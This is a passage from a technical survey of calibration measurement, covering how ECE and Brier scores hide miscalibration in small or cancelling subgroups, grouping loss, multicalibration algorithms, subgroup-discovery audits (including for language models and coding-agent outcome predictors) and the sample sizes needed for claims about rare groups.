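These measures grade alarms rather than probabilities, and the argument for them depends on the assumption that the harm from missing an event grows roughly in proportion to the event's rarity. Nikolopoulos defends this assumption for systemic financial risk, where missing one important event can do far more damage than a fixed penalty would reflect, and for high-quality loan portfolios, where defaults draw regulators' attention whatever the base rate. It is less convincing for a filter, because a request for help with a weapon does not become ten times as dangerous when such requests become ten times as rare. An operator who accepts the assumption can apply it by lowering the threshold on a calibrated probability, without changing the score. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm when the base rate is 1%, and 10,000 times as bad when it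 is 0.01%, the threshold falls from about 1% to about 0.01%.

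## Groups of inputs whose errors cancel in the average (2018 to 2026)

Scoring cases separately by topic, or by any other feature known before the outcome, does not reward dishonest forecasts the way scoring them separately by outcome does. An evaluator who doesn't separate cases by such features can miss a very large error. Suppose a model answers 10,000 requests, 200 of them on a dangerous topic, and states 90% confidence every time.

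| Requests | Number | Right answers | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous topic | 200 | 100 | 50% | +40 points |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 8,900 | 90.8% | −0.8 points |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 0 |

The ECE is zero because the model is right on exactly 90% of all requests. The Brier score is 0.09, since each right answer contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81. A model that was right 90% of the time on every topic would get the same ECE, Brier score and log score, even though this model is right only half the time on the dangerous topic.

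Both measures use only pairs of a stated probability and an outcome, with no information about the requests themselves. They would give the same results whether the 1,000 errors included all 200 dangerous requests or none of them. More data or different bins would not help, since every request has the same stated probability. The newer measures without fixed bins use the same pairs, so they have the same limitation.

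### Dilution and cancellation

Two effects combine to hide the 40-point error, and the first is dilution. The gap in a bin is the average of the gaps of the groups in it, weighted by their size, so a group that makes up a share a of all cases and has a gap of d adds at most a × d to the ECE. Here that maximum is 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 percentage points, which would have been the whole ECE if the model had been exactly 90% accurate on the other 9,800 requests. An ECE of 0.8% would not have caused concern, because a perfectly calibrated model would average about 0.9% by chance alone on 10,000 cases with 15 equal-mass bins.

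Cancellation removes the remaining 0.8 points. The model is underconfident by 0.82 points on the other 9,800 requests, which contribute 0.98 × 0.82, or 0.8 points, in the opposite direction. The two contributions cancel because they fall in the same bin. An evaluator would hardly notice an error of less than one point on the ordinary requests, but it offsets a 40-point error in a group one forty-ninth as large.

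Dilution hides errors only in small groups. If half of all requests had a 40-point gap, they could add 20 points to the ECE. Cancellation can hide errors in groups of any size, as it did for Gupta and Ramdas's two types of patient, each of which made up half of the total.

A model's stated confidence limits how large a group it can get entirely wrong while keeping an ECE of zero. If it states 90% confidence on every request, it can be wrong on every request in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, provided it is right on all the others. At 99% confidence, the group can make up at most 1% of the total.

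### The score lost by treating unlike inputs alike

The model in the example could have had a better Brier score by stating 50% on the dangerous topic and 90.8% elsewhere. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this kind of missed improvement, known as the grouping loss. Among cases with the same stated probability, the true probabilities may differ. For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of those true probabilities, averaged over all cases. The whole score then splits into three parts:

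Brier score = reliability term + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

The irreducible loss is what would remain if the model stated the true probability of every case. If topic is the only thing that affects accuracy, the grouping loss in the example is

0.02 × (0.5 − 0.9)² + 0.98 × (0.908 − 0.9)² ≈ 0.0033.

| Model | Reliability term | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
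| Right half the time on the dangerous topic | 0 | 0.0033 | 0.0867 | 0.09 |
| Right 90% of the time on every topic | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In Murphy's partition, the grouping loss is resolution the model could have had but lacks. The total score is not enough to measure this loss, because nobody knows how much of the total is irreducible.

Good accuracy does not rule out a large grouping loss either. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a classifier that outputs only two probabilities, 0.2 and 0.7. It is calibrated and always predicts the more likely class, but the probability it outputs is wrong for every input.

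Recalibration with temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression does not help, because these methods compute the new probability from the original one alone, not from the input. Dangerous and ordinary requests that were both given 90% therefore get the same new probability.

Estimating the grouping loss is hard because each case has only one outcome, which says little about its true probability. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower limit:

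1. Sort the cases into bins by stated probability, as for ECE.
2. On one half of the data, fit a decision tree in each bin. The tree uses features of the input to divide the bin into regions with different frequencies of the event.
3. On the other half, measure the frequency in each region.
4. Work out the variance of these frequencies within each bin, and average it over the bins.
5. Subtract the variance due to chance, and the variance that arises because a bin pools different stated probabilities.

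If a bin at 0.7 splits into two equal regions with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, the estimated grouping loss for that bin is 0.01 before the corrections. The last correction is needed because wide bins inflate this estimate, even though they make calibration error look smaller.

The result is a lower limit because true probabilities can also vary within a region. In the example, a tree that split requests by topic would detect the whole 0.0033, but one that could split them only by length would detect none of it if length were unrelated to topic. A high estimate is therefore evidence of a problem, but a low one doesn't rule one out.

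Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet test images, but a substantial loss in most of the networks on 30,000 pictures of the same kinds of object in other forms, including paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. One network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was calibrated overall after isotonic regression, but strongly overconfident on one region of the inputs and underconfident on the rest. After looking at the images, they thought the regions partly reflected how realistic a picture was.

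The result was similar for a version of the language model BART trained to recognise five topics in questions from Yahoo Answers. There was no evidence of grouping loss on test questions about those five topics, but there was on questions about five new ones. This is a reason to be cautious when a model shows no evidence of grouping loss on familiar data, since the inputs that worry safety researchers are often unlike the training data.

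The grouping loss is also an average, so it dilutes errors in small groups. In the example, it is less than 4% of the Brier score. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests had a 40-point gap, they would add about 0.00016 to the grouping loss.

### Calibration within every named group

If developers can specify which groups matter, they can require calibration within each one. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call this multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned about discrimination. For example, a lender might give every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a mortgage. These probabilities are calibrated for the community as a whole, but the lender would turn down everyone in it, including members who are very likely to repay.

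The definition starts from a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. For each group S and each stated probability v, take the members of S who receive v. If p is the true probability, the model is multicalibrated when

|E[p | member of S, f = v] − v| ≤ α

for every group and every stated probability, apart from a share of at most α of each group's members. The average runs over the group's own members, so there is no dilution. A group with 2% of the cases gets the same tolerance as a group with half of them. In the example, the model misses the standard by a wide margin, because the gap for dangerous requests is 40 points.

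This standard falls between ordinary calibration and a correct probability for every individual, which nobody could learn from a limited sample. It applies only to groups identifiable from the inputs, so it does not require calibration among, for example, the requests that turned out to be harmful.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm for achieving it, which works by repeated correction:

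1. Start with a probability of 0.5 for every case, or with the output of an existing model.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals. For each group and each interval, collect the group's members whose current probability is in that interval. Skip the collection if it contains too small a share of the group.
3. Compare the collection's mean stated probability with the frequency of the event, estimated from labelled data. If the difference exceeds the tolerance, add it to every probability in the collection, and move any result outside the range back to 0 or 1.
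4. Go through all the groups again, because a correction for one group may upset another that overlaps with it. Stop after a full pass with no corrections.
5. Replace the probabilities in each interval with their average.

Suppose the groups are "dangerous topic" and "all requests", and the tolerance is five points. The 200 dangerous requests have a stated probability of 90% but an accuracy of 50%, so the algorithm lowers their probability to 50%. The stated probability for the other 9,800 is only 0.8 points off, so the algorithm doesn't change it. The Brier score falls from 0.09 to 0.0868.

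The process has to end because each correction lowers the Brier score by at least some minimum amount, and the score cannot fall below zero. If a collection makes up a share b of all cases and has a gap of δ, moving its probabilities by δ lowers the score by b × δ². For the dangerous requests, that is 0.02 × 0.4², or 0.0032. The maximum number of corrections depends on the tolerance, the interval width and the size of the smallest group, but not on how many groups there are.

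Multicalibration therefore need not reduce accuracy, unlike many other fairness requirements. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the same is true for any proper score, although the corrected model is more complex than the original.

The algorithm can also overfit. Each correction changes which collections it examines next, so if it keeps using the same labelled data, it may correct chance variation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk with a method from differential privacy, which limits what a calculation reveals about individual records. The algorithm submits its current estimate for a collection and gets a new figure only if the estimate is clearly wrong.

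Using the method in practice also requires applying the corrections to new inputs. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes a simple way to do this by saving the corrections as a list and applying them to each new case in the order the algorithm made them. A request on the dangerous topic would start at 90%, match the first correction and drop to 50%.

Multicalibration requires someone to specify the groups, which is its weakness for safety work. If the developer lists groups by language and length, and the dangerous requests are spread evenly over both, every listed group will be 90% accurate and the algorithm will change nothing. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest using very large collections of groups, such as every group that a combination of four features can define. With 20 yes-or-no features, that is 77,520 groups. Their basic algorithm checks all the groups one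 by one. They show that finding a miscalibrated group much faster than this is, in general, as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists consider very difficult.

Even a huge collection of groups is limited by the features used to define them. If nothing in the data indicates the topic of a request, no combination of features will separate the dangerous requests from the rest. The guarantees also cover only groups above a minimum size, because smaller groups require more labelled data.

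### When ordinary training is enough

A calibrated model can be badly wrong about a group, but this may not be common. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports 40,000 experiments on this question, using ten models and eight datasets. The models ranged from simple decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters, and the groups included people over 40 with a college education.

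A correction algorithm needs labelled data that the model has not trained on, which leaves less data for training. Hansen and colleagues accounted for this in their comparison by letting the model train on that labelled data too in the runs without correction.

They found that models that were already well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within the groups too, even without the correction. The correction did help models that were poorly calibrated at first. Sometimes an ordinary recalibration method that doesn't use group information was enough to improve calibration within the groups. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites results in which isotonic regression gave better multicalibration on some benchmark tasks than setting data aside for a separate correction. It suggests that part of the difficulty is that the correction algorithms round predictions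 to a limited set of values at every step.

Training often suffices without the correction algorithm. This may be because correcting a group's probabilities lowers the squared error, so a network trained to minimise that error, and flexible enough to make the correction, may already have learned to make it. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* develops this idea for large networks.

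The incentive is weak for rare groups, however, because correcting them barely changes the average score. A network may have few examples of such a group, and training may stop before it has learned how the group differs. The results from Hansen and colleagues are good evidence that a developer with a well-calibrated model can often skip the correction for sizeable groups in familiar data, but much weaker evidence about a dangerous topic that hardly appears in the training data.

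### Finding regions that nobody named

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for miscalibrated groups without a list. They assume that a model makes similar calibration errors on similar inputs, and they let a neural network learn which inputs count as similar for this purpose. Their method has six steps:

1. For each case, subtract the stated probability from the outcome. A positive difference points towards underconfidence and a negative one towards overconfidence, but a single difference is mostly chance.
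2. Take the language model's internal representation of the prompt, and use a small network to convert it into a point in a new space.
3. Estimate the local error at any point by averaging the differences of the training cases around it, with more weight on closer ones.
4. Train the small network to make the squares of these local averages as large as possible. If overconfident and underconfident cases sit next to each other, their differences cancel and the averages are small, so the network learns to move them apart.
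5. Penalise the network if a case has too few neighbours. Otherwise it could isolate every case, and each "average" would be a single chance outcome.
6. On new test cases, collect those with an estimated local error below −5 points into an overconfident region and those above +5 points into an underconfident one. Measure SmoothECE in each.

The first test used artificial data with three clusters of inputs. The model was overconfident in one cluster, underconfident in another and calibrated in the third. The errors cancelled, so the ordinary reliability diagram looked nearly perfect. The estimated local errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones.

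They then tested 12 language models from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. All were base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into chatbots. Three of the four datasets contained multiple-choice questions: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and MedMCQA, which uses medical exam questions. In the fourth, HH-RLHF, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred.

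Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared the SmoothECE of the worse region with that of the whole test set for each of the 48 combinations of model and dataset. The worse region's SmoothECE was higher by at least 0.06, or six percentage points, in 18 combinations. The gap was largest for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, at about 13 points. It was close to zero in many other combinations, and some models were overconfident about everything.

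The worst regions in those 18 combinations contained 41% of the test cases on average. An appendix gives smaller sizes for the same 18, averaging about 26%, with three regions holding less than 5% of the cases. Most of the regions were large by either set of figures. The study therefore shows that a good average can hide substantial errors, but mostly because errors in large groups cancel, so it provides little evidence about rare groups.

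Any method that searches for the worst region will find one that looks bad, even in a well-calibrated model. To check for this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the outcomes in the training and validation data, but not in the test data, and repeated the whole search 20 times for six of the combinations.

| Model and dataset | Excess in the worst region | Average excess after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
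| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| Ministral-3-14B, HH-RLHF | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MedMCQA | 0.084 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HH-RLHF | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| Ministral-3-3B, HH-RLHF | 0.049 | 0.000 |

The real data gave a larger excess than the shuffled data every time, so the method found more than chance patterns. But the shuffled data for Qwen3-8B also gave an average excess above 0.06, so an excess just over that threshold is not convincing without a shuffling check, and 42 of the 48 combinations had no such check. The regions were fairly stable when the search started from different random settings, with correlations between the estimated local errors of about 0.81 to 0.98. The number of combinations with an excess above 0.06 ranged from 14 to 20 when the cut-off for belonging to a region varied between 1 and 15 points.

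Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration over the whole test set, but they often made it worse for cases that had been well calibrated. Adjusting each case's confidence by its estimated local error improved calibration in both overconfident and underconfident regions and left the well-calibrated cases nearly unchanged. The theory of grouping loss predicts this, because only a correction that uses the input can treat two cases with the same confidence differently.

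In several model families, the local errors varied more in larger models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models may improve faster in some areas than in others. The largest model they tested is small by current standards, so the trend may not continue.

The method has two drawbacks for evaluating a rare, dangerous topic. First, the paper acknowledges that it may miss groups with little labelled data, and the penalty for having too few neighbours is designed to discourage very small regions. Second, the method doesn't explain what the cases in a region have in common. On MMLU-Pro, the regions spanned subjects such as law and physics, so an evaluator could not simply report that the model was overconfident about law.

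### A melanoma classifier and age

A medical study used a different test that also needs no list of groups. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) examined the winning model from a 2020 competition to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Its AUC was 0.949 on 10,982 images, 261 of them melanomas. The AUC was 0.942 for patients under 50 and 0.951 for older patients, so the model ranked patients about equally well in both age groups.

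The calibration test trains a second set of models to predict where the true risk differs from the stated risk, using the patient's age and sex, the place on the body, the hospital and features of the image. It then checks, on other cases, whether outcomes differ from the stated risks in the predicted direction, and compares the total difference with what a perfectly calibrated classifier would produce by chance. The test found at least one group whose risk the classifier overestimated and at least one whose risk it underestimated, with the overestimation more pronounced. Apart from the stated risk, age was the most important factor in both.

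Dominique and colleagues again found age to be important in a separate set of 603 images. In the larger set, they also examined two of the classifier's 90 networks. Age was a strong factor in overestimation for the network that did not receive the patient's age, sex and other details, but not for the network that did. Giving a model the relevant feature may help prevent this kind of error, although a comparison of two networks can't establish that.

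This is evidence that a classifier can rank patients well in every age group and still misstate their risks. It is less informative about averages, because Dominique and colleagues do not report an overall ECE. They also set the test's tolerance to zero, so it could detect very small errors, and its result does not show how far off the stated risks were.

### Averages over ten coding agents

In a test of AI agents, the inputs can be grouped by agent. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) audited a predictor that uses a coding agent's work so far to estimate whether it will succeed. Running agents is expensive, so an evaluator may want to stop a run once the outcome is nearly certain. The predictor gives one probability for success and another for failure, and it stops the run when either reaches 95%.

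The data were 4,989 runs by ten agents on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each agent, Cao used a predictor trained only on the other nine. The predictors stopped 2,465 runs as successes and 357 as failures. Their probabilities were on average 1.9 percentage points too high for the runs stopped as successes and 10.6 points too high for those stopped as failures.

Agents differ in how often they succeed, which can itself upset the calibration of a predictor that learned from other agents. Cao adjusted for this using each agent's actual success rate, which an evaluator would not know in advance. The average gaps fell to 1.7 and 4.2 points, but three much larger ones remained:

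| Agent and prediction | Runs stopped | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, success | 235 | 18.6 points | 14.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5, failure | 61 | 11.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, failure | 41 | 11.1 points | 10.5 points |

The success predictions are a clear case of dilution. Before the adjustment, the stated probabilities implied about 48 more successes than occurred. GPT-5 mini's runs accounted for about 44 of the excess, although they made up less than a tenth of the stopped runs. The predictor had given them a 97% chance of success on average, and 78% succeeded.

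The failure predictions had a different problem. One agent, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in all its test runs, but the predictor stopped 25 of them as failures, with an average stated failure probability of 96%. They account for about 24 of the 38 expected failures that did not happen. The adjustment does not work for an agent that never fails, so Cao left Gemini 3 Pro out of the count of large gaps.

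The audit does not show that such predictors are generally unreliable on new agents. Cao also trained each predictor on eight agents and applied it to the remaining two, so that any difference between the pair could not come from differences in training. The median difference between the two agents' gaps was 1.8 points for success and 3.9 points for failure, below the study's preset threshold of five points for widespread variation. Two of the large gaps, GPT-5 mini's for success (about 14 points) and Claude Opus 4.6's for failure (about 11 points), persisted when the training agents, tasks and stopping threshold changed. The second estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 5 to 15 points.

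Neither gap reappeared clearly on a second benchmark, TerminalBench. The predictor stopped no GPT-5 mini runs there as successes, so that gap could not be measured. It stopped 45 Claude Opus 4.6 runs as failures, with a gap of 6 points and an interval from −11 to 26, so the true gap could be zero or larger than on the first benchmark. Cao recommends reporting calibration for each agent and each type of prediction alongside the average, and checking the predictor on a new agent before using it to stop that agent's runs.

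## How many cases a claim about a rare group needs

With only 45 runs, Cao's estimate of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench was bound to be rough. If an event has frequency p in a group and the evaluator tests n independent cases, the 95% margin of error on the observed frequency is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The evaluator knows the stated probabilities exactly, so the calibration gap has the same margin. The last column below shows how many random requests are needed to get that many cases from a group that makes up 2% of traffic.

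| Cases in the group | Margin, frequency near 50% | Margin, frequency near 10% | Random requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 8 points | 2,500 |
| 200 | 7 points | 4 points | 10,000 |
| 384 | 5 points | 3 points | 19,200 |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 2 points | 50,000 |

Detecting very large errors takes far fewer cases. The model in the previous section stated 90% confidence on a dangerous topic and was right half the time. Suppose an evaluator tested it on 20 such requests and it got 10 right. The margin of error would be 22 points, but a model that was right 90% of the time would get 10 or fewer right in less than one in 100,000 such tests. About 1,000 random requests would therefore be enough to reveal the 40-point gap, provided the evaluator examined that topic separately.

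Rare failures are much harder to rule out. If a model fails on none of 300 cases, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is clearly wrong. A model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the rate could still be about 1%. A filter that gives these cases a 0.1% probability of harm could therefore be understating the risk tenfold, even if none of the 300 is harmful. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate after n cases with no failures is 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases from the group with no failures. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for accuracy, which have a nonzero width even when every case has the same outcome. For no failures in 300 cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.3%.

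### Why ECE makes small groups look worse

When outcomes are near even, a perfectly calibrated model tested on 50 cases in ten equal-mass bins has an average ECE of about 18%, by the noise formula from the section on bins (0.8 × 0.5 × √(10/50)). With 5,000 cases, the average is 1.8%. An evaluator who compared a group of 50 with the whole test set of 5,000 would therefore measure an ECE about ten times higher for the group, even if the model was perfectly calibrated on both.

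In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) found this problem in a classifier for malignant skin lesions. Their data had about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned cases. The classifier ranked lesions about equally well in both groups, but several calibration measures were worse for dark-skinned patients. When they cut the light-skinned test set to the size of the dark-skinned one, the differences disappeared.

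That alone is not conclusive, because a smaller sample can also hide a real difference. They therefore simulated a model with known probabilities and found that ECE depended strongly on sample size when the model was well calibrated, and less so when it was badly calibrated. Calibration loss, the improvement in a proper score from recalibration, was much less sensitive to sample size.

When matching sample sizes, it is better to draw many samples of 50 from the larger group than just one, which would leave most of that group unused. The evaluator can then compute the ECE of each sample and see where the small group's ECE falls among them.

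Calibration measures that avoid bins can also be too high on small samples. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, studied the integrated calibration index, which averages the absolute gap along a smoothed reliability curve. They trained a model on 8,830 heart-attack patients to predict death within 30 days, and tested it on samples of different sizes from 32,000 other patients. The index averaged 1.30 percentage points with 500 patients and 0.44 with all 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have averaged 1.20 points with 500 patients, so nearly all of the 1.30 points could be noise. For a worse model, trained on only 500 patients, the index fell much less between the same two sample sizes, from 1.94 to 1.59.

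The correction that worked best in their simulations shrinks all the estimated gaps by a single factor, chosen so that the shrunken gaps, with chance variation added back, would produce the observed average. For simulated models with no calibration error, the correction reduced the index by 52% to 66%. For miscalibrated models, the index's typical distance from its true value changed by −7% to +10%, depending on the smoothing method. In the heart-attack data, the corrected index still fell from 0.67 with 500 patients to 0.39 with 32,000, so even corrected figures are not fully comparable between groups of very different sizes.

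The distortion matters less when the real error is large. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, drew 100 samples at each of several sizes from the 771 items in the WinoBias test. The average ECE was 26.3% for samples of 50 items and 24.0% for samples of 500. The standard deviation across samples fell from 3.8 points to 0.8, but the second figure is too small because samples of 500 from only 771 items overlap heavily. *meval* (2025), which presents a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, describes ECE as ill-suited to such comparisons because it depends on sample size.

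### Picking the worst of many groups

Suppose a model is 80% accurate in each of 100 groups, and the evaluator tests 50 cases from each. The standard error in each group is 5.7 points. The lowest of 100 such results is on average about 2.5 standard errors below the true value, so the worst group will appear about 66% accurate. If the model always states 80% confidence, it will seem overconfident by 14 points in that group, although it is perfectly calibrated in all of them.

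Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated this situation in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* for six common measures of how much performance differs between groups, including the gap between the best and worst groups. All six overestimated the differences, and the overestimate grew when the same total number of cases was divided among more groups.

The bootstrap, the usual way to get an interval, repeatedly draws new samples from the observed cases and recalculates the result. In 1,000 simulated tests of 100 groups with the same true performance, the 95% bootstrap interval for the variance between groups never included the true value, zero. Subtracting the average sampling variance corrected the estimate but not its interval, because drawing new samples adds more noise. When Lum and colleagues subtracted the variance from both sources, more than 99% of the intervals included zero. On a standard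 income dataset, the ordinary intervals indicated that a classifier's recall differed by race and by age, while the corrected ones included zero.

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, searched 1,000 automatically generated groups, some with as few as ten members, for the one with the largest calibration error. They measured error by the range of the running total that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues proposed. When they recalibrated a model that predicted which Californian households owned a tablet computer, its overall range fell from 5.7% to 0.4%, but the range in the worst group rose from 41% to 53%. A perfectly calibrated model would have averaged about 20% in groups of that size.

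Guy and colleagues therefore divide each group's range by the standard error expected from a calibrated model, then multiply the result by the standard error for the whole test set. On this scale, recalibration reduced the worst result from 5.7% to 1.7%. But they acknowledge that the scaling also shrinks real errors in small groups. The previous section's 40-point gap on the dangerous topic would count as about 6 points. For a rare and dangerous group, an evaluator should also report the unscaled gap and its margin.

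### Signed gaps and deliberate oversampling

The simplest alternative to ECE in a small group is the signed mean gap, which is the calibration gap of the whole group with its sign kept. For a calibrated model it averages zero at any sample size, because chance raises it as often as it lowers it. With 50 cases and roughly even outcomes, its typical size is about 6 points, compared with 18 for ECE in ten bins. But opposite errors within the group cancel. With enough cases, the evaluator can split the group at the operator's threshold and report one gap for each side.

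An evaluator who can recognise the group from its inputs can also test more requests from it. Suppose the evaluator can afford to label 1,000 requests, and the group makes up 2% of traffic. A random sample would contain about 20 requests from the group, which gives a margin of error of 22 points. If the evaluator instead labels 500 random requests from the group and 500 from the rest, the group's margin falls to 4.4 points.

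The overall figure then needs reweighting, with each ordinary request counting 49 times as much as one from the group. If w_i is the weight of case i and p_i its stated probability, the standard error of the signed gap for a calibrated model is

√(Σ w_i² p_i(1 − p_i)) / Σ w_i.

In this example, with probabilities near 0.5, the overall margin increases from 3.1 to 4.3 points, which is usually worthwhile for someone worried about the group. The evaluator still has to search about 25,000 requests to find 500 from the group, but only has to label the ones chosen. If the evaluator searches with a keyword filter, the result applies only to requests the filter can find.

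The cases must also be a random sample of the group. Testers who look for failures will overstate how common failures are. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) accept that such a search cannot estimate average performance, but show in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that it can still be used to test whether a model falls below a required accuracy in any sufficiently large group.

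Their method treats the test as a series of bets. Suppose the model should be at least 90% accurate in every such group, and an auditor suspects that it is only 50% accurate in one. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and draws random cases from the suspected group. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the model meets the standard, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This remains true even if the auditor switches groups or stops at any point.

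In simulations, an auditor who knew where the failure was could often prove it with 15 to 25 cases. The test shows that a failure exists but doesn't measure its size. Passing it also means little if the auditor is bad at finding failures. In the experiments, systems with a real failure often passed when the auditor used a less effective search strategy. Zhou and colleagues tested for low accuracy, not miscalibration, and looked only for groups that made up at least 5% of the inputs.

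### Local audits with simultaneous intervals

If an evaluator tests 100 groups and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five will look miscalibrated by chance. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. With 100 groups, this correction raises the number of cases needed per group for a 5-point margin of error from 384 to about 1,210. An evaluator with limited data can instead test only whether any poorly calibrated group exists, which *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) describes as much more feasible than identifying the group.

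Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, combine several of these precautions in an audit that finds its own groups:

1. Randomly assign 40% of the data to model development, 30% to finding groups and 30% to testing them. Records from the same hospital stay together.
2. On the second part, train a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome. Two cases are similar if many trees put them in the same final branch. Sort similar cases into groups, called pockets, and fix the rule for assigning new cases. A second set of pockets comes from a simpler linear model.
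3. On the third part, test only pockets with at least 100 cases. For yes-or-no outcomes, the model's own probabilities must also imply at least ten events and ten non-events.
4. Calculate each pocket's signed mean gap and its standard error.
5. Simulate thousands of results with no real gaps, and record the largest gap in each, measured in standard errors. Use a high percentile of these maximums, instead of 1.96, to set the width of every interval.

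The intervals are meant to hold for all the pockets in a set at once, so the evaluator can look at the worst one without further correction. An interval that includes zero shows how large an error the data can rule out, but not that the pocket is calibrated.

In simulations with independent cases and no real errors, the audit raised a false alarm 3% to 5% of the time. The rate rose to 9% when cases came from 150 correlated units, such as hospitals. In tests with errors planted in one region of the inputs, the audit located the smaller of two error sizes better than every available alternative in 12 of 15 scenarios. It did worse than a method that learns from the model's own errors when the affected feature was unrelated to the outcome. This could be a serious weakness if a model misjudges a topic on which harm is as common as elsewhere.

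They also audited two chest X-ray classifiers for fluid around the lung. Neither had a detectable overall error, but both understated the probability of fluid by 23 to 28 percentage points in a subgroup containing 3% of the images. This is good evidence that an acceptable average can hide a severe error in a small group.

Another audit covered APACHE IVa, a widely used score for predicting deaths in intensive care. Overall, the score predicted that 11.0% of patients would die, and 8.1% did. In a low-risk pocket with half of the patients, it predicted 5.4%, and 2.4% died. It also overstated the risk in a pocket of mostly ventilated patients, but that result would not meet the stricter threshold that the simulations suggest for correlated cases. Modenesi and colleagues call this part exploratory because they added it after seeing the test outcomes.

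One subgroup of neurological patients could not be tested because a single hospital supplied more than a fifth of the patients. Tests of language models need the same caution, because 300 variants of one prompt give much less information than 300 unrelated requests. The margins in the table above would be far too narrow for such variants.

Splitting the data leaves few test cases from rare groups. If only 30% of the cases are available for testing, an evaluator needs about 16,700 cases in total to get 100 from a group that makes up 2%. If the event has a 1% probability within that group, meeting the requirement of ten expected events takes about 167,000 cases in total.

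### What theory says about multicalibration

Multicalibration requires approximate calibration within every group in a collection, so the evaluator must have enough data for the smallest group at every level of stated probability. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, worked out how much data makes every measured gap close to the true one. Let ε be the permitted difference between the two, γ the smallest group's share of all cases, and ψ the smallest share of a group that falls in any range of stated probabilities that the evaluator checks. For a finite set of possible models, the number of cases must grow in proportion to

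1/(ε²γψ),

multiplied by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of groups and models. They also proved that no method can improve on the dependence on ε, γ and ψ.

This matches the simple margin of error. With ε = 0.05, 1/ε² is 400, close to the 384 cases in the table. If the smallest group is 2% of the total and the smallest range holds a tenth of that group, one case in 500 falls there, so getting 400 takes 200,000 cases, before the logarithmic factor. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of cases needed, and halving the group's share doubles it. Adding more groups of the same size raises the number comparatively little.

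Building a multicalibrated model is a different problem from measuring the gaps of an existing one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the number of cases needed to build one grows as 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the largest permitted calibration error over the groups, calculated like ECE. For ordinary calibration, the number grows as about 1/ε², because a model can predict the estimated base rate for every case. Halving ε takes about eight times as many cases for multicalibration and four times as many for ordinary calibration.

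The lower bound applies even to models that randomise their predictions, and even if the number of groups grows very slowly as ε shrinks. If the number of groups is fixed, the rate returns to 1/ε², since a developer can estimate one frequency for each combination of group memberships. But with 20 overlapping groups there can be more than a million combinations. Predicting more than the probability of an event requires even more cases. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that the number grows as 1/ε⁵ for a model that predicts the mean, variance and skewness of a quantity together.

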